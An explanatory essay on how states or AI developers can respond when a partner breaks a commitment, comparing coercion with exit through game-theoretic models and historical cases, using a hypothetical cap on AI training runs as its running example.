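# Enforcing commitments against a state or AI developer that breaks them: when to coerce and when to leave

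## What can a party do when its partner breaks a commitment?

No world police force exists to make states keep treaties, and courts often cannot enforce a company's voluntary promise to the public. When one party breaks such a commitment, the parties that kept their side have to enforce it themselves. Broadly, they can pressure the offender until it complies again, or they can stop dealing with it. Governments have long faced this choice in arms control, trade and environmental protection. It now also arises for treaties that would limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) and for AI companies' safety commitments.

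Suppose that two states, A and B, have agreed to cap AI training runs. A training run is the computation that produces a new AI model. A large one keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months, and the two states have fixed a maximum amount of computation for any single run. A then discovers a data centre in B where a run has already passed the maximum. B is the non-compliant party. A, which has kept its own runs under the cap and stands to lose from B's conduct, is the aggrieved party. A has roughly six options:

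- Tolerate the breach, and go on observing the cap.
- Complain, in private, in the treaty's own meetings or in public, without imposing any cost beyond embarrassment.
- Suspend its own performance for a time, with the agreement still in being. A might start a run above the cap, or close its data centres to B's inspectors.
- Exclude B, by removing it from the agreement or denying it the benefits of membership while the others carry on. This takes at least three parties, since a two-state treaty without B is no treaty.
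- Coerce B, by imposing or threatening costs that will stop if B returns to compliance.
- Exit, by ending its own participation in the agreement, or in the wider relationship, whether or not B changes.

A government will usually combine several of these, and it normally complains before doing anything harsher. Doing nothing is also risky, because small violations can grow. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, describes how a state can begin with an intrusion too small to provoke a reaction and then enlarge it imperceptibly. It gives the example of a truce whose violations grow without ever presenting a sudden challenge. B can use the same tactic against a numerical cap, exceeding it by 2 per cent, then by 5, then by 20.

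### Coercion, deterrence and compellence

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, distinguishes brute force, which takes the thing wanted, from coercion, which makes somebody give it up. If A destroys the data centre, the run stops whatever B would prefer. If A cuts off B's supply of chips until B halts the run, A is trying to change B's decision. For this to work, B must expect the harm and be able to avoid it by giving way. Schelling adds that the two sides' interests cannot be wholly opposed. Coercion can work only if complying is better for the other side than suffering the threatened harm, and if the coercing side cares more about getting compliance than about inflicting pain.

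Coercion in Schelling's sense includes two kinds of threat. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep an adversary from starting something. Compellence is a threat meant to make an adversary do something, including stopping or reversing what it has already begun. With the cap, A deters by announcing beforehand that any run over the maximum will bring an embargo. Once such a run is under way, A has to compel its partner to stop it.

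Deterrence and compellence differ mainly in timing and in who has to move first. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and the side that makes it hopes never to carry it out. Compellence needs a deadline, because without one the other side can keep putting off compliance. It also usually requires A to start the punishment and continue it until B acts, whereas a deterrent threat promises punishment only if B acts. A must therefore be able to withstand the harm its own measure does to it for as long as the pressure takes to work.

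A party using compellence must also decide how much to demand. Schelling observes that "Stop where you are" is simple, while "Go back" leads to "How far?" A might want B to halt the run, delete the partly trained model, or admit inspectors to every large data centre. Schelling says the decision is easier when the offence is a discrete, well-defined activity, because the obvious limit may then be not doing it "at all". That limit is clearer for a single training run than for a dispersed programme of smaller runs that B could combine later.

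Enforcement after a breach is thus compellence, so the list above defines coercion narrowly, as imposing costs that will stop if the non-compliant party returns to compliance. B, the target, has to believe both A's threat and A's assurance. A threat is credible if the target expects A to carry it out if the target does not comply, and an assurance is credible if the target believes A's promise that the punishment will stop once it does. Schelling's gunman who calls out "One more step and I shoot" also implicitly promises not to shoot if the other man stops, since without that promise the other man would have no reason to stop.

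Readers may find these words confused in the military literature. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, reports that a draft of American military doctrine used "compellence" for what Schelling called brute force, which would reverse his meaning.

### Exit, voice and breach

The standard account of leaving is *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by another economist, Albert Hirschman. A customer who dislikes a firm's product can switch to a competitor, which Hirschman called exit, or complain to get it improved, which he called voice. Members of a club, a political party or an alliance can also leave or complain. A complaint is more likely to work when it comes from someone who could leave, but if the most demanding members leave early, the organisation loses the people whose complaints would have been most effective. Loyalty makes members less willing to leave and so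 gives voice time to work. Complaint in the list above is pure voice. Coercion also aims to change the other side's conduct, but it attaches a penalty to the request.

For treaties, exit has a more technical meaning. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) uses the word for a state's unilateral withdrawal from a treaty under the treaty's own withdrawal terms. Withdrawal ends the state's future obligations under the treaty, but the state remains answerable for violations it committed before the withdrawal took effect.

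Exit in this sense differs from breach, although scholars of international relations have often called both "defection". Helfer finds six differences. Exit is public, since a departing state must notify its partners, whereas a state in breach often hides what it is doing. This publicity lets a state use exit to contest a rule or to satisfy groups at home. Exit is also lawful, so the remaining parties cannot respond with the countermeasures that international law permits against a violation. Different domestic officials may be responsible for each. In the United States, Congress can put the country in breach by refusing to fund what a treaty requires, while on the conventional view the president may withdraw without Congress. Exit also affects a state's reputation differently, and usually harms it less, provided that the state leaves treaties rarely and explains why. Finally, exit affects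 how treaties are drafted, because an exit clause works as insurance and states that have one may accept deeper commitments than they otherwise would.

Instead of cheating, B could have given notice, waited out the period that the treaty prescribed and then begun its run. A would have had no breach to punish under the treaty, though it could still have pressed B by outside means such as trade. B gets this protection only if it meets the conditions for withdrawal. If a state ignores them and stops performing, international law treats the withdrawal as ineffective and the state as a party in breach. An open violation is also a breach rather than a withdrawal. Helfer mentions "noisy" breaches, in which a state violates a treaty in full view because it wants the terms revised.

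### Telling coercion from exit

Some measures look like both coercion and exit. A measure is coercion if it ends when the other side complies, and something else, most often exit, if it continues regardless. This test comes from Schelling's requirement that a compellent action be "one that can be stopped or reversed when the enemy complies", since otherwise the enemy gains nothing by complying.

A threat to leave is the first case that is hard to classify as coercion or exit. Suppose A gives formal notice of withdrawal from the cap and says it will cancel the notice if B shuts down the run before the notice expires. A is using the exit procedure, but this is coercion because the measure ends if B complies. Helfer describes how the United States did something similar with the Warsaw Convention on air travel. It filed a notice of denunciation to bring about a change in the rules on airline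 liability, then withdrew the notice before it took effect because it had got what it wanted. The United States was demanding new terms rather than compliance with old ones, but its threat had the same structure. If A's notice expires and A leaves for good, the coercion has failed and A has exited. If A leaves with a standing offer to return once B complies, its departure still counts as coercion because it keeps pressure on B.

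A state that imposes a trade embargo stops dealing with its target, but its purpose may be coercion, exit or brute force. In June 1945, after French forces occupied an Italian province against Allied plans, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. This was coercion, because France could get the supplies back by withdrawing. A might instead stop exporting chips to B because it no longer wants B as a customer on any terms, which is exit from the trading relationship. Or A might do it to deprive B's data centres of hardware, whatever B promises, which is brute force without violence. Schelling's remarks on jail illustrate how this differs from coercion. A prison meant to keep criminals out of mischief succeeds by the number it holds, while a prison meant as a threat succeeds when few people have to be put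 there. The embargoes look alike from the outside, so an observer has to look at the terms on which A offers to lift the ban, and at whether A lifts it once B has met them.

Suspension in kind means answering a breach by withholding the same performance. For example, if B exceeds the cap, A exceeds it too. This is coercion if A goes back under the cap when B does. If A uses B's breach as an excuse to keep training regardless, it has in substance left the agreement, even if it calls the measure a suspension. A can halt its training run as soon as B complies, but the models both parties trained in the meantime still exist. A suspension of inspections or chip sales is easier to undo completely.

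Exclusion, too, can either coerce a partner or end the relationship. The legal scholars Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) call it "outcasting", which they define in *Outcasting* as denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership, without physical force. According to *Outcasting the Aggressor*, a study by a Milan scholar of international law, the ancient practice of ostracism now takes the form of exclusion from international organisations. Exclusion is coercive if the other members will readmit the state once it complies, whereas permanent expulsion only changes who belongs.

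The test is harder to apply to duties that never finish. B complies with a cap only as long as it stays under it, so A cannot wait until B has finished complying before it lifts an embargo. Schelling says that in such cases the threat must either come with some pledge, guarantee or hostage, or be one that the coercing side can resume. A measure still passes the test if A lifts it when B returns to compliance and can reimpose it if B relapses.

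### The prisoner's dilemma and the repeated game

Game theorists model these choices by assigning each player a numerical payoff for each outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. In the table, the first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps the cap | B exceeds the cap |
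|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A exceeds the cap | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A keeps the cap, B gets 5 by exceeding it and 3 by keeping it. If A exceeds the cap, B gets 1 by exceeding it and 0 by keeping it. B does better by exceeding the cap whatever A does, and the same is true for A. If they play only once, both exceed the cap and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had kept it.

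Suspension in kind both protects A and punishes B. While B cheats and A complies, A gets 0 and B gets 5. If A responds by exceeding the cap too, each gets 1, so A gains one point and B loses four.

States usually deal with each other more than once. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice each period, and each can base its choice on what the other did before. How much that matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next period counts relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next period is worth 2.7 now. The factor is low when a government is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last. A payoff of 3 in every period, starting now and continuing forever, is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 that is 30, and a payoff of 1 in every period is worth 10.

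Now let A follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: keep the cap until B first exceeds it, then exceed it for ever. If B breaks the agreement, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 this comes to 14, far below the 30 that B gets by complying. Setting the two sums equal shows where the balance tips:

3/(1 − δ) = 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ = 1/2.

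Above one half, B does better to comply. Below it, the quick gain is worth more than everything B loses later.

Grim trigger can only deter. Once B has exceeded the cap, A keeps punishing whatever B does, so B has no reason to return and the rule fails the test for coercion. Under tit for tat, A copies B's last move, so the punishment ends one period after B returns. B gets 0 in the period when it returns, because A is still punishing, and 3 in each period after that. At δ = 0.9, this is worth 27 to B at the moment of return, compared with 10 for staying in breach forever.

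As Helfer objects, players in the standard game can only cooperate or defect, and neither can leave. The game can include leaving as a third move, which pays a fixed amount whatever the other player chooses. This amount, called the outside option, is what a party gets if the relationship ends. If the outside option is 2 per period, for instance, A would rather leave than stay in mutual breach, which pays 1, but would rather keep a working agreement, which pays 3, than leave.

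A fixed payoff for leaving assumes that B's actions no longer affect A once A has left. Helfer borrows a definition from the political scientist John Orbell and colleagues, who say a person has exited when their payoff no longer depends on how many of the others cooperate or defect. Withdrawal from a treaty may be legally valid without meeting that definition. Shared harm is damage from a breach that reaches the aggrieved party even after it has left the agreement. If B's oversized run produces a model that causes a disaster across borders, A suffers the same harm as it would have as a member, and its outside option is worth less by that amount.

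## When is coercion worth more than leaving?

A party with a good outside option loses little by leaving after a breach, so it has less reason to coerce the other side. A small model makes this more exact. Nobody has measured its quantities for a real dispute, and the numbers below are hypothetical, but they show which quantities matter and whether each favors coercion or leaving.

### The aggrieved party's decision

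Take A again, whose partner B is in breach. Let v be what A gets if B returns to compliance. If A does not coerce, it will either leave now or tolerate the breach, and m is the value of whichever is better. Coercion costs A an amount c, in lost exports for instance, and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, A ends up with f. On average, then, coercion is worth

pv + (1 − p)f − c.

A should coerce if this is more than m. Collecting the terms in p gives p(v − f) > m − f + c. Success is worth more to A than failure, so v − f is positive and A can divide by it:

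p > (m − f + c)/(v − f).

The table applies this to three situations, all with v = 10 and c = 1.

| Situation | m | f | Chance of success A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late supplier, alternatives stay open | 6 | 6 | 25% |
| Late supplier, alternatives close | 6 | 4 | 50% |
| Polluter | 2 | 2 | 12.5% |

The late supplier has contracted to sell A machine parts and keeps missing its dates. A can buy the parts elsewhere, which is worth 6 to it. If A can still do so after trying coercion and failing, success leaves it 3 points better off than switching at once (10 minus 1 for the attempt, compared with 6), and failure leaves it 1 point worse off. Coercion is then worth trying if it has at least a one-in-four chance of success. But the other sellers may have promised their output to someone else by the time A gives up. In that case, failure leaves A 3 points worse off than switching at once, and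 coercion needs at least even odds. A would do well to reserve some capacity with another seller before it threatens the late supplier.

Coercion is not justified if c is greater than v − m, even if it is certain to succeed. A should therefore never spend more than 4 on coercing the late supplier, or more than 8 on coercing the polluter.

The formula counts c, the cost of coercion, against A whether or not B gives in. But A may lose almost nothing by making a threat that B obeys at once. If A bears c only when the threat fails, the three thresholds drop to 20, 43 and 11 per cent. Since compellence usually means starting the punishment before B gives in, the original, higher thresholds are the safer guide.

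### When leaving does not stop the harm

A buyer can end late deliveries by dropping the supplier, but a country downstream of a polluter has the same dirty river whether or not it stays in the river treaty, so leaving is worth only 2 to it. If coercion has a one-in-five chance of working, it is worth 5.8 on average against a supplier with available competitors, slightly less than the 6 the buyer gets by switching. Against the polluter, coercion is worth 2.6 on average, which is more than leaving. Leaving therefore works better against a bad trading partner than against a polluter or the builder of a dangerous technology.

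Climate change is the clearest case for coercion over leaving, because a country can't escape the harm by leaving. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) models climate treaties with a single stock of greenhouse gas that every country adds to and that damages them all. A country that leaves because its partners emit too much saves the money it would have spent on its own cuts, but it still suffers as much warming, and somewhat more once it emits freely itself. Tolerating the breach may not be stable either. Harstad points out that a country can have a reason to emit more today because the larger stock will push the others to emit less later.

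Leaving the AI cap would let A start a large training run and avoid falling behind, but an accident with B's model could still harm A, and A's own hurried run might cause another. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) likewise assumes that when two countries race, both suffer the catastrophe if either one rushes.

A measure that fails as coercion can still do some good. An embargo on chips may slow B's training runs even if B never gives in. Suppose a failed embargo is worth f = 3 to A, while leaving is worth 2. With c = 1, the threshold is (2 − 3 + 1)/(10 − 3), which is zero, so A should impose the embargo however small the chance that B complies. A is then relying more on brute force, in Schelling's sense, than on coercion.

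Hirschman (1980), a follow-up article with the same title as his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, describes a similar division among consumer goods. A firm will lose customers if its food tastes worse, he writes, but will face protest if its food is a health hazard. His main example is shareholders. Investors concerned only with returns mostly followed the Wall Street rule of selling the stock if they disliked the management. But when the complaint was pollution or racial discrimination, large private universities, under pressure from campaigns such as "Campaign G.M." in 1970 and 1971, generally kept their shares and pressed the companies to change.

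Selling would have rid the universities of the shares without reducing the pollution, as the model would suggest. Hirschman's own explanation is that people can find it rewarding to take part in a public cause, so protest stops feeling like a burden. The shareholder example fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right.

He also gives a case in which both sides lose by leaving, although there is no shared harm. A firm that buys a specialised part from one of a few possible suppliers may have spent years teaching that supplier its requirements, and would have to start again with another. The supplier would lose its own investment too, so both firms have a reason to argue before they separate.

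If A has a poor outside option, B can see that A has nowhere to go and may ignore a threat to leave. Some theorists have concluded that power comes only from being able to leave at little loss. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, disputes this, arguing that constrained exit can lead people to organise and press for change together. If both views are partly right, a low m could lower p in one way and raise it in another. The threshold of 12.5 per cent means that A can accept a low chance of success, but it is no evidence that the actual chance is good.

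### When the threat of leaving is enough

So far p has stood for everything about B. Now take B's side, before any breach, and suppose that A has no embargo or other sanction available. All A can do is leave for good once it sees B cheat. The calculation is the one for grim trigger, except that after cheating B gets its own outside option, e, in every period instead of the payoff from mutual breach. With R for B's payoff when both comply, and T for its payoff when it cheats while A complies, B will comply if

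R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δe/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δe, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − e).

In the earlier table, T = 5 and R = 3. With these payoffs, A's threat to leave deters B only if B's discount factor is at least 0.4 when e = 0, 0.5 when e = 1, and 0.67 when e = 2. When e = 3, B does as well alone as inside the agreement, so the threat has no effect however patient B is. The threshold for e = 1 is the same as under grim trigger, where A responds to a breach by exceeding the cap forever. If B would be worse off alone than in mutual breach, leaving deters it better than grim trigger does.

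Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, arrive at the same condition from a model of evolution. In each round two players decide whether to associate. If both agree, they play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If either refuses, both live alone from then on and get z per round. A conditional cooperator cooperates until its partner cheats and then leaves, and strategies that earn more become more common. A population of conditional cooperators can resist cheats when

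z < (5β − 2)/β,

where β is the chance that a player survives to the next round. Solving for β gives β > 2/(5 − z), which is the condition above with β for δ and z for e.

The model also shows that a moderate outside option can help cooperation. If that option's value, z, is above 3, everyone ends up alone. If it is below 1, a population of cheats can persist, much as in the ordinary repeated game. When z is between 1 and 3 and β is high enough, conditional cooperation is the only stable outcome, because a cooperator who leaves a cheat earns more than two cheats who stay together. Slightly outside the limit, a mixture of the two can survive, and at z = 2.5 and β = 0.75 the formula gives seven conditional cooperators for every cheat.

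Khodarinova and Webb give both players the same outside option, but two states in a dispute, A and B, will usually have different ones. A wants a good outside option for itself and a bad one for B.

Leaving can also deter a polluter, though it does not protect the party that leaves. In Harstad's simplest climate treaty, one violation ends cooperation and every country goes back to emitting as it likes. The members don't need to know who cheated, so the treaty can work even when they observe only total emissions. A country that cheats gets twice its compliance payoff for one period and nothing after the collapse, so it complies if δ, the weight it gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's, is at least 1/2. If countries are less patient, the treaty must require smaller cuts. At δ = 0.4, they will make only 80 per cent of the cuts that the members would ideally choose.

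Harstad extends the condition to weaker enforcement. If the others notice a violation only half the time, his formula requires a δ of at least 2/3. If they always notice but forgive after two periods, it requires about 0.62. If they forgive after one period, no δ is high enough, because the violator gains as much immediately as it loses later. None of this enforcement keeps a country in an agreement it would rather leave. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, in 2011 after finding its targets costly to meet.

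### Partners who can start afresh

B's outside option depends on whom it can deal with next. If B can immediately find a new partner who does not know why the last one left, it can cheat each new partner in turn. It then gets 5 in every period, so no discount factor makes compliance worthwhile.

*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) studies players who may leave after any round, find a new partner at random, and carry no record with them. Under these rules, there is no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates from the first round, because a player who defected and left would earn more than all the others.

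One remedy is a probation period. New partners begin with mutual breach, or in practice with small stakes, and move to full cooperation only after some rounds, so that B has something to lose by moving on. With the payoffs used here, one round of probation is not enough, because B gains 2 by cheating (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in the next period (1 instead of 3), when the loss counts for less. With two rounds, B loses 2δ + 2δ², which exceeds the gain when δ is above about 0.62. This threshold is the same as for a two-period punishment in the climate treaty, because two rounds of probation are also a two-period punishment, carried out by the new partner since the old one could not.

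In simulations by Graser and colleagues, average cooperation was 42 per cent higher when players could leave, across the range of benefits and continuation probabilities tried, although they warn that the exact number depends on that range. When players can leave, cooperators stay together, while cheats keep returning to the pool of unattached players and increasingly meet one another there, so a cheat's outside option gets worse.

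They also compared leaving a cheat with staying and defecting in return. Leaving did better unless cheats were so common that the next partner would probably be one too, and in those populations cooperation was already dying out. A's decision also depends on how common cheats are, because m is high when most other possible partners are honest.

Hirschman describes a market in which this sorting never happens. Dissatisfied customers switch among several equally bad firms, and each firm gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. The firms feel no pressure and may not even find out that their customers are unhappy.

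Arms treaties look quite different from an anonymous pool, because a great power that breaks one cannot find another comparable great power to sign with, and other governments will know its record. The threat of leaving should therefore work better for arms treaties than in the anonymous model, provided that B wanted the agreement.

### A short future

The discount factor must also account for the risk that the relationship ends for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct. If the relationship survives each period with probability s, B's effective discount factor is δs. With δ = 0.9 and a 10% risk of ending each period, this is 0.81, which is above all three thresholds for the threat of exit. With a 40% risk, it is 0.54, and the threat works if B's outside option is 0 or 1 but fails if it is 2.

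*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) lists unstable governments, elections and unpredictable domestic pressure to break an agreement as some of the reasons states discount the future. In theory, a known end date is even worse for cooperation. B has nothing to lose by cheating in the last period. A expects this, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Fearon gives this argument little practical weight because it fails when the players do not share certain knowledge of which period is the last.

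A state might also expect to end the game by winning it. If B believed that one AI training run would put it permanently beyond its rivals' reach, it would have little reason to care what they did afterwards. Whether a lead in AI could do this is disputed. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks, would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, so the leading state would still have to live with a rival able to destroy it. He reasons that nobody could test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and that the defender could add decoys or new ways of delivering its weapons.

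If Fearon is right, rivals will have to deal with each other for longer than people who expect a decisive lead suppose. But Karl Mueller, in another chapter, emphasises that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that expects a decisive lead will discount the future just as heavily whether or not it is right.

A short future also affects A's choice, because A has to get results before the harm is done. An embargo that takes two years to hurt B cannot stop a training run that will finish in four months, so p is close to zero for that purpose, however much the embargo eventually hurts B.

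### A long future and the fight over terms

Even if a long future makes compliance easier to enforce, patient states may not find it easy to agree. Fearon's 1998 article explains that two states must settle on a deal before they can enforce it, and they usually want different deals.

His model has two phases. First, the states bargain over two possible versions of an agreement. Each holds out for the version it prefers, and both go without the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. Then they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the version they chose. Patience helps sustain cooperation in the second phase, for the reasons already given, but it makes both states hold out longer in the first. A patient state gives more weight to the future benefits of its preferred version and is less bothered by a delay in reaching agreement.

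Let x and y be what the two versions are worth to the state that prefers x, let k₁ and k₂ be what each state loses per year without an agreement, and let r be the yearly discount rate, which is close to zero for patient states. When the states do not settle at once, the average time until one gives in is

(x − y)/(r[1 + k₁ + k₂ − (x − y)]).

In Fearon's example, x = 1, y = 0 and both yearly losses are 5. The average wait is one year at a discount rate of 10 per cent (a discount factor of about 0.9), two years at 5 per cent and ten years at 1 per cent.

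Fearon notes that the model also describes renegotiation once a trade war or similar conflict has begun, so it applies directly to coercion. A may want B to delete its oversized AI model and admit inspectors, while B offers only to halt the run. Each may hope that the other will give in first. If each year of an embargo lowers A's payoff by half a point, a two-year standoff gives c = 1, as in the worked cases, and a ten-year standoff gives c = 5. With c = 5, A should not coerce the late supplier, and should coerce the polluter only if the chance of success is above 62.5 per cent.

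Harsh terms also risk being broken. In Fearon's model, a lopsided agreement between equally powerful states is harder to enforce than an even one, because the state that gets less is more tempted to break it. If A holds out for everything it wants, B may agree and soon break its word again.

Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to face each other for decades, which in the standard theory should have favoured arms control, but they ran a costly arms race instead. Fearon quotes a June 1955 memorandum in which US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Monitoring was also an obstacle, because the Soviet government refused inspections on its territory. Reconnaissance satellites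 removed much of that difficulty in the 1960s, and the two sides could then bargain seriously over missile limits. The hardest questions were which missiles to count and what levels to set.

In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations in the 1960s, governments did not make the decisive concessions until just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. Later, in the Uruguay Round, the parties let similar deadlines pass while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies.

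These cases are consistent with the model but do not test it. Fearon says he could not measure discount rates well enough to compare states, so he used the expected life of an agreement as a rough substitute. He also allows only two versions of the deal. Where states can offer any compromise in between, some bargaining models predict immediate agreement and others still predict long delays. The record of negotiations is also misleading, because states seldom bargain seriously over a deal they do not expect to be able to enforce. A historian who looks only at serious negotiations will find many quarrels about terms and few about cheating, even if the fear of cheating prevented other talks from starting.

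### What the model leaves out

These calculations all assume that A knows whether B has cheated. Khodarinova and Webb exclude errors by the players, and Harstad's extension covers violations that go unnoticed, but not false accusations. False alarms matter most when A leaves at the first suspicion. If A wrongly concludes in one period out of ten that an honest B has cheated, the relationship has a one-in-ten chance of ending each period even if B complies. This lowers B's effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81, just as an equal risk from outside the relationship would. Such mistakes are easier to correct under coercion, since A can lift an embargo when B proves its innocence, though B may by then have retaliated.

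Anger can affect the choice between coercing and leaving. Harstad leaves reciprocity and irrationality out of his model, saying they are harder to observe in international policymaking than in daily life. Hirschman's remark about the rewards of protest suggests how they could matter. If a government's public enjoys seeing B punished, c may be negative for that government, and when m = f the formula then favours coercion even if it has no chance of success. Anger in B can weaken the case for coercion. A population that resents foreign pressure may want its leaders to hold out even after that has become more harmful than complying, which lowers p.

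The model also treats each state as one decision-maker, but the people who bear the losses from coercion are often not those who benefit. Exporters may bear most of c, while v goes to the public. Fearon observes that leaders must first win over their own agencies and interest groups, which can make a new offer so difficult that they repeat the old one. During the arms race, Dulles and President Eisenhower thought the competition was costly. According to the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose work Fearon discusses, the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not, because an arms build-up served their institutional interests.

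## What makes a threat of punishment work?

The chance that coercion succeeds, p, depends on how B weighs its gain from the breach against A's threat and A's assurance.

### The target's decision

Let g be what B gains by continuing the breach, and s what A's penalty would cost it. B expects to suffer the penalty with probability q if it persists. If it complies, it expects A to lift or withhold the penalty with probability r, which leaves a chance of 1 − r that it suffers anyway. If compliance without a penalty counts as zero, persisting is worth g − qs to B and complying is worth −(1 − r)s. B complies if −(1 − r)s is greater than g − qs, which simplifies to

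s(q + r − 1) > g.

The table works this out for s = 10 and g = 4.

| Chance of penalty if B persists (q) | Chance of relief if B complies (r) | s(q + r − 1) | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 7 | Complies |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | Refuses |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 3 | Refuses |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5 | Complies |

Credible assurance that compliance will bring relief matters exactly as much as credible punishment. A threat that A will probably carry out (q = 0.8) works when B is fairly sure that complying will bring relief, but fails when B sees only a 50 per cent chance of it. Even a certain penalty fails if complying gives B only a 30 per cent chance of escaping it, while a penalty that A would impose half the time works if compliance reliably ends it.

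A can sometimes make up for a weak assurance with a harsher penalty. At q = 0.8 and r = 0.5, doubling s to 20 raises the left side to 6, and B complies. But if q + r is 1 or less, no penalty is harsh enough, because B is at least as likely to suffer it after complying as after refusing.

### Why a target may expect punishment either way

Saddam Hussein's government seems to have reached that point in the 1990s. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) traces its reasoning using captured Iraqi documents and tape recordings. After the Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its programme for weapons of mass destruction and let inspectors in, but disclosed only what it thought its opponents already knew. Its leaders gradually concluded that complying would never end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". With r close to zero,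 even severe sanctions gave him no reason to comply.

Pauly gives several reasons why a target may fear punishment even after it gives in. The coercing state may be using diplomacy as cover for an attack, or may intend to exploit the target once it is weaker. It may threaten the same penalty to enforce other demands. Its allies, or another branch of its own government, may be able to punish the target whatever the negotiators promise. A confession may also reveal offences that the coercing state did not know about and provoke new demands.

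A coercing state can do something about each of these except outright bad faith. In the 1980s South Africa's leaders saw no point in giving up their nuclear weapons programme to escape sanctions, because they expected the sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. Pauly's remedy is to give each demand its own penalty, so that the target gains something by meeting one of them. In the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Obama administration made clear that it was bargaining over the nuclear programme and not over Iran's missiles or foreign policy. Before Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, American and British officials privately showed the Libyans what they had learned from penetrating the black-market network that supplied the programme. Libya could then admit to the programme without revealing much that they didn't already know. A could do the same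 with the training cap by showing B its evidence of the oversized run before asking for a full declaration.

Pauly's main argument is that steps that make a threat more believable often make the assurance less believable, which he calls the assurance dilemma. Suppose A starts with q = 0.8 and r = 0.9, then passes an embargo law that only its legislature can repeal. B now thinks the penalty is nearly certain (q = 0.95) but doubts that the legislature would ever vote to end it, so r drops to 0.4. The left side of the condition falls from 7 to 3.5, and B refuses. Congress created this kind of problem in 2017, when it restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia for interfering in the 2016 election.

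Greater power also makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances less credible, according to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro. They presented a nationally representative sample of Americans with a hypothetical confrontation with China, and varied China's relative power and its past record of restraint. A record of restraint made China's assurances more credible, and respondents were most willing to accept its demands when they believed both the threat and the assurance. A government with secret intelligence and its own survival at stake might reason differently from citizens imagining a crisis, but the result helps explain why a strong state can fail to coerce a weak one.

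A state can easily lose its reputation for restraint. Eight years after the Libyan bargain, American and British airpower helped overthrow Muammar Qaddafi, who had accepted it. Some penalties come with no assurance that compliance will end them. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, sees little expectation that governments will lift their limits on China's access to advanced chip-making technology, whatever China does. Such limits may slow China down, but they give it no reason to change its policy.

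### Can the enforcer afford its own penalty?

An embargo also hurts the state that imposes it, so B may suspect that A is bluffing. *Sanctions* (Eaton and Engers, 1990) shows that the threat of a costly penalty can be credible if the penalty depends on what the target does next. In the paper's model, A and B take turns. B chooses how far to comply, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and A sets the level below which a sanction applies. The sanction starts automatically when B's compliance falls below that level and stops when B's compliance reaches it again. The threat can produce compliance without A ever imposing the sanction.

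The result changes if A imposes the sanction for a fixed period regardless of what B does during it. There is then always an equilibrium in which A never imposes sanctions and B never complies. Other outcomes are possible, but A gets concessions only if it imposes sanctions at least sometimes. A government can write an automatic link between sanctions and the target's behavior into law, as the United States did with the Jackson Amendment, which made normal trade terms conditional on free emigration.

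How far B complies depends on which side can better endure the sanction. Let a be B's level of compliance. In one of Eaton and Engers's examples, the sanction costs B 1 − a/2 per period and costs A 1/2 + a/2, so it hurts A more, and B less, the more B is already giving. If the two are equally patient and can respond to each other quickly, compliance settles where the costs are equal:

1 − a/2 = 1/2 + a/2, which gives a = 1/2.

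B does half of what A wants. If A lost a quarter of a point less by imposing the sanction, B would do three quarters of it, and if A lost half a point more, B would do nothing. Patience matters just as much. With the original losses, B complies fully if it discounts the future at twice A's rate, and not at all if A discounts at twice B's rate. In *Sanctions* (1992), the published version of the paper, Eaton and Engers combine patience and the ability to bear harm into "toughness", and find that A's gains depend on its toughness relative to B's.

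They also find that a milder sanction can sometimes achieve more than a harsher one. With exactly the costs above, the model has a second equilibrium, in which B complies fully. A insists on full compliance in this equilibrium because B would respond to a slightly smaller demand by giving nothing. If the sanction hurt B a little more, B would also accept the smaller demand, so A would have a reason to settle for less and compliance would fall back to about half. No government could tune an embargo that finely, but the example shows that a harsher penalty can make A more willing to compromise.

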